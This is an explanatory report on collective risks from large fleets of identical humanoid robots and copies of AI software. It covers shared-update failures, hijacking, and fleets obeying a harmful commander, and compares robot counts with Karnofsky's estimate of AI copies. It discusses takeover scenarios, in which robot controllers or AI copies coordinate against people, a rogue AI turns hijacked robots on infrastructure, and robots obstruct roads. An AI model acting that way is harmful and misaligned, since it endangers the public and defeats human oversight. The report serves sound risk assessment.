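# Collective risks from large numbers of copies of capable robots

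## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Collective risk from robots is the danger that many robots of one design pose together, beyond the injuries each might cause alone. Engineers have long studied how a machine can hurt the people near it, and AI safety researchers study what could go wrong when capable software runs in very many copies. Both concerns apply to humanoids, which are robots of roughly human shape that can work in places made for people. Manufacturers now produce humanoids in series and load the same software into each one. The question is whether a million copies of such a robot could pose more than a million times the risk of one.

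Total harm can grow faster than the number of robots when many fail at once, but ordinary accidents give no reason to expect this. If each robot has a one-in-a-million chance per day of seriously injuring someone, and the robots fail independently, a million of them cause one serious injury a day on average. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million, so an ambulance service can plan for these injuries. Suppose instead that each day brings a one-in-a-million chance that a fault in the shared software makes every robot injure someone. The average is still one injury a day, but nearly every day passes without any, and on the day the fault occurs, a million people need help at once. Many of them will die of injuries that a hospital could have treated had they arrived one at a time.

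The number of robots also matters to whoever has to respond to them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, that robots of all kinds, including self-driving cars and drones, will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to oversee them. This alone proves little, because the danger depends on how many machines would do the same harmful thing at the same time. Cars already outnumber police officers without bringing down the state, because each car has its own driver going somewhere for his own reasons. Copying can also reduce the danger, since a maker who finds a fault in one robot can correct it in all of them.

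### How a modern robot works

Humanoids, self-driving cars and delivery robots are all embodied agents, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a machine they control. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, add that such systems learn through perception and action, and they concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing name for the latest stage of robotics. This report does not require that an embodied agent learn, because a robot whose software never changes can still hurt people.

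Four parts of a robot system matter when judging these risks. The body consists of the frame, motors, hands, battery, cameras and other sensors. The controller is the software, on the robot or on a remote server, that decides what the robot does. The network link connects the robot to its owner and its maker. The operator sets the robot's tasks or steers it.

The household humanoid NEO, from the American company 1X, combines a robot body, an AI model and remote human control. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the body is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and is soft to the touch, with two wide-angle cameras in the head. An AI model named Redwood controls the legs and hands together. The owner sets chores by voice or in an app. For a chore NEO hasn't learned, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees the home through the robot's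 cameras and moves its body using a virtual-reality headset. Controlling a robot from a distance in this way is called teleoperation. In one early press trial, a person steered every movement, and NEO still needed more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator. 1X also uses these sessions to train the model that runs NEO, so a session in one home can change how other NEOs behave.

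Teleoperation limits how many robots can work at once. If every robot needs a human operator, a million working robots need roughly a million operators, any of whom can refuse or raise the alarm. Robots that work without operators have neither this limit nor this safeguard, so a simple count of robots is misleading. The better measure is the effective number, which is the count adjusted up or down for the hours the robots are available, their ability to act without a human operator, and their performance relative to a person.

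The software that lets a robot act alone is increasingly a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on a broad mass of data and then put to many uses. The kind that drives robots is the vision-language-action model, which, as Perlo and colleagues explain, treats control as the prediction of the next token, or small unit of data, in a sequence of images and words. If the instruction is "put the towel on the shelf", the software splits the sentence into pieces of words and the camera image into small patches, and turns every piece into numbers. The network then predicts what comes next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, except that some of its outputs stand for movements, such as lowering the elbow a few degrees or closing the fingers a little more. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras supply a new image, and the cycle repeats several times a second or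 faster. In some designs, the network's output goes to a second, quicker network that produces smooth motion directly.

The network in such a system learns a skill from recorded examples rather than hand-written rules, and the maker hopes that the skill will carry over to towels and shelves that appear in none of them. The Californian company Figure tested this in September 2026 with its controller Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that had supplied no training data. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials of tidying, folding towels and making beds, against 9% for a comparable model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that they have had no independent peer review.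 More important for collective risk, Figure kept the controller fixed for each task instead of adapting it to each home. A maker who can do that can sell the same controller to every customer, and any weakness in it then reaches all of them.

Robots that share a design and a controller are copies of one another. A fleet is all the robots that one maker or operator can update or command. Commands usually travel over the network link, as do remote updates, which let a maker send new controller software to many robots without touching them. Owners want remote updates because they bring repairs and new abilities, as they do on a phone. But updates can also change how a robot behaves, so its behavior on the day of sale is a weak guide to its behavior a year later. Vermeer and colleagues describe a stark version of this fear, in which millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving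 an adversary armed with AI.

A software update cannot strengthen a motor, enlarge a battery or add fingers to a robot that has none. A robot with a small on-board computer also cannot run a very large model by itself, but it can be controlled by a large model on a server while it stays connected. Anyone judging a fleet should therefore consider what its robots could do under the best controller they can run or connect to, as well as what they do under the current one.

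### When harm reaches a whole society

Vermeer and colleagues use a four-level scale to grade the harm that people might do with robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They illustrate each level for three kinds of wrongdoer.

| Who directs the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
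| An individual | Stalking, extortion | Lone or occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | No entry |
| An organised group | Threats against opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| A hostile state | Threats against leaders, personnel and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency | General warfare |

The steps have examples, but no number of deaths or sum of money separates considerable damage from catastrophic damage, so two careful people could grade the same event differently. It helps to define society-level harm as harm that police, emergency services or the state cannot contain with their ordinary means. Stalking and occasional assaults fall below that threshold, however grave they are for the victims, and general warfare is far above it. The third step includes harms on both sides of the threshold, because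 emergency services can usually contain one mass-casualty event, while an insurgency is almost by definition something that the police have failed to contain. The threshold also depends on the place, since a hundred simultaneous incidents might overwhelm a small town but barely strain a capital city.

The blank entry for individuals is questionable. It makes sense if one person can get hold of only a few robots, but much less sense if one employee can sign an update for a whole fleet, because that employee would have power that only an army had before.

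The scale omits several kinds of harm. Vermeer and colleagues expressly exclude robots that a state builds for itself and sends to war, which may be the most likely way for robots to kill large numbers of people. The warfare in their bottom row is an attack on the United States with robots already at work there. Every row also involves a human wrongdoer, so the scale has no place for accidents, such as a faulty update that injures thousands, or for an AI system that turns robots against people on its own, although Vermeer and colleagues raise that possibility in their text.

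The slow loss of human influence is even harder to classify, because it needs no violence. People have influence over employers and rulers partly because both need their work. Perlo and colleagues argue that owners of capable robots would rely less on human labour and have less reason to heed workers' needs, while customers would come to depend on the owners for goods and services. They think this concentration of power might eventually make a coup easier. The process would involve no single emergency for the police to contain, but its result could be as hard to reverse as a lost war. An assessment limited to the four steps would miss this loss of influence, so it has to be judged separately, as does war between states.

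### Four routes to collective harm

Robots could reach society-level harm by four routes, which differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm.

In a common-cause failure, one fault, update or attack makes many copies fail at the same time. No one has to intend it. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that does not understand why a full glass of milk should not stand on a tilted table. Every copy would share that blind spot, but they would spill milk at different times, as each came across a tilted table. The danger becomes collective when something makes the copies fail together, such as a bad update that reaches the whole fleet overnight.

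Hijacking means taking control of robots away from their rightful operator. The intruder may break into the software or, as Vermeer and colleagues suggest, may only need to send the robots malicious instructions that their controllers accept. An attack that stops a fleet without steering it is a common-cause failure, not a hijacking. In the worst case Vermeer and colleagues describe, a hostile state or a rogue AI uses hijacked robots to attack infrastructure across the country.

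The robots might also act together without human direction, because their controllers pursue some end that their makers did not want. This is more demanding than the other routes, because the controllers must pursue the same harmful aim, or at least compatible ones, and the robots must coordinate while people try to stop them.

Lastly, the robots may work as designed and obey a commander who means harm, such as a head of government, a general or the owner of the company. Good security doesn't prevent this, because the commander is authorized to control the robots. Human soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a robot will refuse only if someone has built refusal into its controller.

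The idea of such dangers predates any working humanoid. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, about a factory that makes and sells artificial workers made from synthetic organic matter. Robot soldiers first kill more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's order. Later the robots organise a revolt, seize firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships, and set out to kill all mankind. One of the factory's managers estimates that robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and that a hundredth of them would be enough. Meanwhile, human births have stopped because people have become superfluous. The managers rely for safety on the secret formula that robots need to make more robots, and on a plan for national factories whose robots would speak different languages and so never unite. The 1989 Star Trek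 episode "The Measure of a Man" also deals with copying artificial workers, but in it the makers are a danger to the copies. A scientist wants to dismantle the android Data in order to build thousands like him, and Data's captain argues in court that a single android is a curiosity but thousands would be a race. The captain's friend Guinan has already warned him of "an army of Datas, all disposable", in a scene that the writer Alan Shapiro reads as being about slavery.

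### Three cases

How much each route matters depends on how many robots there are, who makes them and what they can do without people. We compare the routes for three robot populations.

The present stock is about 50,000 humanoids. This figure is based on shipments for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, as reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) and ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The other two populations are hypothetical, and neither is a forecast.

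In the ten-million case, a few makers have built ten million capable robots, 200 times the present stock. If four makers shared the market equally, each could send one update to 2.5 million robots. That makes this the natural case for studying shared faults, hijacking and the power of whoever commands a fleet.

In the billion case, there is roughly one robot for every eight people, and the industry that builds the robots uses them to build more. The doubling time is how long a stock of robots, or the industry that builds them, takes to double in size. A robot population is self-sufficient if it can power, repair and replace itself without human labour. As long as it is not self-sufficient, people have leverage over it without weapons, because they can withhold electricity, spare parts and new machines. Čapek's managers relied on similar leverage, the formula for making robots, until one of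 the characters burned it.

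## Counting the robots and grading what each can do

Market researchers count how many humanoids makers ship but not how many still work, so we have to estimate the present stock from shipments. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, puts world shipments at over 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome, and at about 16,000 for 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), for a total of about 54,000 in 21 months. Jiemian News' *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* reports growth of around 508% for that year, which implies that makers shipped only some 3,000 robots the year before. Some of these machines will have broken down and others probably sit unused in storage, so 50,000 is a reasonable round figure for the robots that an owner could switch on today.

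### Why the counts differ

Other counts vary widely. For 2025, they range from about 7,000, in the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (IFR, 2026), to the 18,600 that the bank UBS expected, as Longport reported. For the first half of 2026, they range from 19,100 worldwide, in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), to over 40,000 from China alone, in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts in between include those of the research firm Omdia (cited in All About Industries, 2026), Counterpoint Research (2026), and a Chinese industry alliance (cited in ChinaTechNews, 2026).

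| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7,000 | – | Full-size robots for commercial and professional use |
| Omdia | 13,317 | – | Worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 | Worldwide, including wheeled models |
| IDC | 18,000 | – | Worldwide |
| UBS | 18,600 | – | Worldwide |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | Worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | – | over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
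| National humanoid robotics industry group | – | over 40,000 | China only, method undisclosed |

The IFR's total is low because its rules are strict. It counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres that are meant for uses beyond research and entertainment. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) adds that a robot must look human and operate autonomously in an environment designed for people, though it need not have legs, and that consumer and military models are excluded. The height rule probably excludes a large part of the market, since small robots such as the Unitree G1 and the AgiBot X series dominate shows and research. The IFR also counts only sales by 238 service-robot suppliers and does not scale the result up to the whole industry.

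Even so, Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies that wanted data for improving AI models had bought many of the 7,000 robots. The figure is therefore not a count of robots at work. The federation, however, describes the robots as intended for work beyond research.

The other 2025 counts range from 13,317 to 18,600, and incomplete information about the makers explains much of the spread. Omdia credited Unitree with about 4,200 robots, but Unitree then announced that it had delivered over 5,500, roughly 30% more (Shen, 2026, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*). Omdia's figures also leave fewer than 3,000 robots for all the makers outside its top three, while the maker-by-maker list in IT Brief Australia implies at least 4,800 for a dozen of them. Correcting both figures would raise Omdia's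 total to about 16,500, close to Counterpoint's.

Even a single maker's output is hard to determine. Unitree's listing prospectus, which Liao cites, reports that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. Fewer were sold than shipped because some customers had not yet accepted their robots by the end of the year. In an earlier statement, which AAP reprinted, the company claimed to have produced over 6,500.

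Makers also disagree about what a humanoid is. AgiBot's range includes full-size, half-size and wheeled models, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Unitree objects that a wheeled robot isn't a humanoid, even if its head and torso look human, and El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) interprets this as implying that Unitree would still lead a ranking of two-legged robots.

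For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counts 19,100 robots and Counterpoint counts 22,000. Most of the difference comes from the two leading makers. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 1,300 more robots and Unitree with at least 1,100 more, which together account for about 2,400 of the 2,900 difference. Forbes notes that both firms rank the same five makers in the same order, so they seem to describe the same market but disagree about how many robots its two leaders delivered.

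The figure of 40,000 is much harder to reconcile with the other figures. Counterpoint estimates that AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700 robots. If that is right, the other Chinese makers must have shipped over 23,000 for China's total to reach 40,000, but Counterpoint's estimate for all other makers worldwide is about 5,300. Liao points out that the report behind the 40,000 figure did not disclose its method, and neither did a March report that put China's total for the whole of 2025 at 14,400.

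A broader definition might close the gap. Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers keep for their own use, according to Global Times (2026), and a count that included them would be higher. Cheap consumer models can also raise a total quickly, though those from the Chinese company PrimeBOT can't explain the figure for the first half of the year, because deliveries only began in October. PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th personal robot to its 10,000th in two weeks in the autumn of 2026, at a starting price of 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), Global Times reports. Until the industry group publishes its counting rules, Counterpoint's 22,000 is the safer basis.

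Which robots to count depends on the collective harm under study. A count of the robots that one bad update could reach should include those a maker keeps in its own training centre, because they run the same software as robots in shops. It should also include wheeled robots, even though they can't climb stairs. For physical attacks, size and strength matter more, and the IFR's height limit becomes useful. For the risk that human workers lose their bargaining power, the relevant count is the number of robots that do productive work.

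### Who makes them, and how they compare with other robots

The five largest makers are all Chinese. In Counterpoint's figures, individual makers' market shares changed considerably between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, but the combined share of the top five hardly changed.

| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
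| UBTECH | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Galbot | 5% | 5.0% |
| Booster Robotics | Outside the top five | 5.3% |
| Leju Robotics | 2.9% | Outside the top five |
| Top five together | 86% | 85.0% |

UBTECH's shipments rose from about 1,000 robots in six months to roughly 3,200 in three, helped by a new lifelike series for reception desks and guided tours. AgiBot's quarterly shipments stayed close to their earlier level, so it lost share mainly because others grew. Adding 2025 shipments gives AgiBot about 19,000 robots in the field and Unitree about 17,000. Each company made roughly a third of the present stock, so a fault shared by one company's robots could affect up to about a third of all those in use. American makers account for far fewer robots: Omdia credits Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics with 150 humanoids each in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), and IT Brief Australia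 gives totals only in the tens for Figure and Agility.

Humanoids are still a tiny part of the robot population. Factories had about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, a hundred for every existing humanoid, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* (2026) puts new installations that year at 603,000. The IFR's suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, most of them domestic machines. At that rate, four months of consumer robot sales exceed the number of humanoids in the ten-million case.

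These millions of machines have not put society at risk because each is limited in what it can do. An industrial arm typically stands in one place, often behind a fence, and repeats a programmed movement. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around but has no hands and very little strength. A humanoid could combine the vacuum cleaner's mobility with the arm's strength, and add hands that open doors and use tools. How far today's humanoids achieve this varies enormously from task to task.

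### Record runs and ordinary work

Humanoids perform best in athletics. In 2026 one ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 kilometres an hour and finishing almost seven minutes faster than the human world record (Barez, 2026, *AI robots can go rogue*). A year earlier the time had been over two and a half hours. Other humanoids have since beaten people over shorter distances. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the robot Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, and cleared 2.88 metres from a standing start.

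The half-marathon winner followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, and a human crew trailed behind it in case something broke. Running also repeats one motion thousands of times on ground that hardly changes, whereas clearing a kitchen requires working out what each object is, how to hold it and where it belongs. The race is therefore weak evidence about housework or repairs. But it shows that a humanoid's body, which remote updates can't improve, can already outrun any person on prepared ground.

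Robots are far behind at working with their hands. Even in Figure's own home trial, the robots failed to finish 44% of their chores. UBTECH's Walker S robots have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts in factories, but only on trial production lines. The IFR still lists robust manipulation among the advances humanoids need before they become practical everyday tools. Bieller told Reuters that carmakers, among the first to adopt humanoids, run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of them in their plants.

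A small increase in a robot's success rate can greatly increase the number of robots one person can look after. Suppose a robot picks up an item every ten seconds and succeeds 99 times out of 100. It fails about every 17 minutes, so a person who needs two minutes to fix each failure can look after about eight robots. If the robot succeeds 9,999 times out of 10,000, it fails about once every 28 hours, and the same person can look after about 800. Someone watching the robot would barely notice the improvement, but it nearly eliminates the cost of the operator's labor per robot and leaves the operator little chance to notice that something is wrong.

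Today's robots seem to be nearer the lower end of that scale. All About Industries writes that they often still lack industrial reliability. ITHome reports that robots in shops have shown weaknesses that laboratory tests miss, because the goods keep changing and the robots have to work around the clock. Even so, Galbot's robots in Chinese pharmacies have moved from a pilot to daily operation.

Batteries limit how long a robot can work. Humanoid Guide's *Ubtech humanoid revenue jumps 2200% in 2025* reports UBTECH's claim that its Walker S2, which handles loads of 15 kilograms, swaps its own batteries and can run 24 hours a day. That is a claim about the robot's design, not a record of robots running continuously. A robot that changes its own battery still needs a charged spare within reach, so whoever controls the charging station has a way to stop it.

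When counting robots, the most important limit to consider is their dependence on human operators, but there is little evidence on this. The IFR says that most current applications are specialised and often require teleoperation. UBS judged that only a few robots could complete even simple industrial tasks on their own, but did not give a number.

How buyers use their robots is another clue to what the machines can do. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, reported in full by El Diario Web, has 33.6% in entertainment, 27% in data production and research, 19% in guiding visitors, 12.8% in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics. IDC (2026) similarly found over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%. The firms may mostly be labeling the same uses differently, because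 Counterpoint's figures for everything except data production and research add up to 70.3%. But Smart Analytics Global also describes factories, warehouses and other controlled settings as the main route to commercial scale, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). That fits poorly with a total made up largely of shows and tours.

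Repeat orders would be a better guide than any of these shares. UBS analyst Phyllis Wang argues in Yicai's *Repeat Purchase Rate Is Top Indicator to Evaluate Humanoid Robot Industry* that whether early industrial customers buy more robots matters more than how many robots makers ship. A factory may buy ten humanoids out of curiosity, but it is unlikely to buy a thousand unless the first ten were useful.

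### From a count to an effective number

The effective number combines the count with these limits:

**effective number = robots × share of hours available × share able to act without an operator × performance relative to a person**

The present stock of 50,000 robots amounts to 450 person-equivalents (50,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3) if each robot is available for 30% of the day, or about seven hours, one in ten can act without an operator, and those robots perform at 30% of a person's level. Ten million robots would amount to 16 million person-equivalents (10 million × 0.8 × 1 × 2) if they were available 80% of the time, all of them could act alone, and each did twice as much as a person. With the same inputs, a billion robots would amount to 1.6 billion.

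Every input except the number of robots is an assumption. For the present stock, the evidence allows some rough limits:

| Input | Assumed value | Rough range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 50,000 | 48,000 to 75,000 | Shipment counts since January 2025, without the IFR's narrower one |
| Share of hours available | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 | Lower end a guess; upper end UBTECH's design claim |
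| Share able to act without an operator | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.18 | Lower end a guess from UBS's "only a few"; upper end the share shipped to factories and warehouses |
| Performance relative to a person | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.1 | Lower end NEO's slow trip to the refrigerator; upper end the half-marathon |

The lower total for robots adds Omdia's count for 2025, Smart Analytics Global's for the first half of 2026 and Counterpoint's for the third quarter. The upper total replaces the first two with figures from UBS and the Chinese industry group. The range for robots acting alone is the least reliable, because where a robot works is a poor guide to what it can do. For example, a robot that guides visitors round a theme park may need no operator, while a factory robot may need an operator all day.

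Multiplying the lower ends gives about 10 person-equivalents, and multiplying the upper ends gives about 15,000. Even the upper figure is less than half the size of New York's police force, and it would be spread over many cities. The share of robots that can act alone contributes a factor of 18 to the range, while the dispute over shipments, which takes up most of the published discussion, contributes a factor of only 1.6. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore measure how often operators step in rather than try to settle the argument about wheels.

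The formula counts hours as a share of the whole day, so a person-equivalent is someone who works around the clock. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the 16 million person-equivalents in the ten-million case could do the work of about 78 million employees. That conversion is irrelevant in an emergency that lasts an hour, when the number of robots with charged batteries matters instead. An attacker who can choose the time would wait until most of the robots are charged.

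The formula also multiplies averages, which gives the right total only if the inputs are unrelated, but owners are likely to use their most capable robots the most. If the one robot in ten that can act alone is available for 80% of the day, while the others are mostly idle, the current stock comes to 1,200 person-equivalents instead of 450.

The inputs can also change at very different speeds. Factories have to build more robots before the count rises, but a new controller could raise both the share able to act alone and their performance as fast as the makers can distribute it. If every robot in the present stock could work alone at a person's level, the effective number would go from 450 to 15,000 with no new machines. That is an upper limit, since many of these robots are too small or too weak for much human work. Ten million robots with today's abilities would amount to only 90,000 person-equivalents.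 Growing the present stock to ten million would multiply the effective number by 200, and better robots could multiply it by nearly 180, so a forecast of shipments covers only about half of the potential growth.

The most serious weakness is the last term, because no single figure describes how well a robot performs. The same machine can be faster than any human over a half-marathon and useless at mending a pump. Averaging the two gives a number that is wrong for both. Nor do poor performances always add up, since ten robots with a tenth of an electrician's skill don't make one electrician. For collective risk, the formula has to be worked separately for each task that could do harm. Applied to the present stock, again with assumed inputs, it gives very different answers:

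| Task | Share of hours available | Share able to act without an operator | Performance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of ordinary work | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 450 |
| Repairing an unfamiliar machine | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Blocking a road | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 36,000 |

A robot can block a road just by walking into it and stopping. This takes no dexterity, and reliability hardly matters because a robot that falls over or runs out of power is still in the way. The figure of 36,000 is a high estimate, since it ignores the doors, stairs and distances between the robots and the nearest important road. Police can also drag away a 30-kilogram machine. But harmful tasks often demand less skill than useful ones, so a fleet may be able to obstruct an ambulance years before it can replace mechanics.

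## Comparing copies of robots with copies of AI software

Each additional humanoid robot has to be built in a factory, but an AI system without a body can be copied onto any suitable computer that is available. Copies of software could therefore far outnumber robots. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based an argument on this possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes.

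Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and assumes for illustration that it appears around 2036. He estimates that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. He leaves open whether the copies would ever turn on people, but claims that if they did, and worked together, they could defeat all of humanity even if no copy were smarter than a skilled person. He compares them to a huge and growing population of experts on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet.

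### How the estimate works

Developers train a large model once, at enormous cost, and can then run it many times at a small cost per copy. The usual measure of both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Karnofsky's estimate is a division:

**copies = training computation ÷ computation one copy uses in that time**

He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that a running copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one copy uses about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The compute used for training could therefore run roughly 317 million copies for a year. Because the copies run continuously, they would work as many hours as about 1.5 billion full-time employees who each work 1,800 hours a year.

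Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation a human-level system would need, partly by comparing it with the human brain. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run a system is a tenth of her central estimate. He adds that her central assumptions, taken together, would imply even more copies, because they give a higher ratio of training computation to running computation.

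The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run each copy. If training took only 10²⁷ FLOP and running a copy took as much compute as before, the computers that trained the system could run about 317,000 copies for a year, which is fewer than the number of people in the US armed forces.

### What has changed since 2022

Karnofsky's training run of 10³⁰ FLOP is not yet feasible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Dean (2025) assumes in *Compute Forecast* that training uses 40% of that capacity. At that rate, all the AI chips in the world would need about four years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. If human-level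 software is developed before the stock of chips grows much larger, its training run will have been smaller than Karnofsky's, and the computers used for it will be able to run fewer copies.

His estimate of the computation needed to run a copy looks more realistic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model from the American company OpenAI, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to generate one token. A person thinks at about eight tokens a second, so matching that pace takes roughly 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky assumed. But GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person to do the same work, typically 100,000 to a million for a programming task that takes someone an hour. Generating that many in an hour takes between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range.

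Two other factors reduce the number of copies. Developers now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each problem, which increases the computation needed to run each copy but not to train the model. The first software to match the best human experts might therefore run in quite small numbers. Chips also use less of their capacity when running a model, which Epoch AI assumes is 5 to 30%, compared with Dean's figure of 40% for training. That difference alone would cut 317 million copies to between 40 and 240 million, although running a model requires less precise arithmetic than training, which offsets some of the reduction.

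Epoch AI also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with its 2025 hardware, starting from about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in an eight-hour day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of programming tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the methods gives a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain, gives around 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this gap 500-fold, but its figures imply about 70-fold. With either figure, the choice of method changes the estimate far more than a year or two of new chips would.

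Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow beyond the first few hundred million, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. But they could only rent chips that have already been made. Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, limited by the supply of fast memory and by the capacity to package chips together. His forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's 20 million. Research into efficiency doesn't have these limits and could let existing chips run more copies.

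Copies of AI software can also think faster than people. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. If one copy at that speed could replace 50 people, the million copies would amount to 50 million people. This forecast is much more speculative than his chip forecast because it assumes that AI improves extremely fast in 2027.

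### Copies already at work

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has published a rare count of software copies in use. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little guidance) were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". The count excludes all the copies that serve Anthropic's customers. No outsider has confirmed it, but Anthropic promises independent evaluators access to its internal data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

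As with robots, a count of agents is not an effective number. According to Inc. Russia, an Anthropic study of its own workforce found that the agents' combined hours overtook the employees' hours in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. If Anthropic's over 3,500 employees work 40 hours a week, six times their hours equals only about 5,000 agents working around the clock. The study's agent hours may not be directly comparable with the count of 30,000 agents, but the gap suggests that many of those agents were idle at any given moment.

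They may well have been waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents waiting for human input cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

### Could anyone use so many workers?

A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would struggle to give them anything useful to do. Someone would have to divide up the work, put the tasks in order and check the results. Many inventions also need prototypes, trials and official approval before anyone can sell them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeats Anthropic's examples of things that more intelligence can't speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or holding an election before the constitution allows it.

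Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Human review of code has become a bottleneck there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and Inc. Russia reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Amdahl's law explains why adding agents helps less and less. If people must do a tenth of a job and software does the rest instantly, the job gets done ten times as fast, however many copies share the software's part.

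The total gain so far seems modest for such a large workforce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can do little to check these findings, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

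Defenders of Karnofsky's argument can reply that AI research itself could probably absorb many workers. *Counting AGIs* points out that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers produced the recent progress in AI, so a similar number of human-level copies should speed it up substantially. Copies could also manage other copies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

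Much of the delay at Anthropic, however, arises because agents stop until a person answers, and copies working against people would have no reason to wait. The objection therefore weakens the economic case for hundreds of millions of copies more than it weakens the case that they would be dangerous. Physical delays would still slow hostile copies, because even one with a brilliant design for a weapon would have to get someone or something to build and test it.

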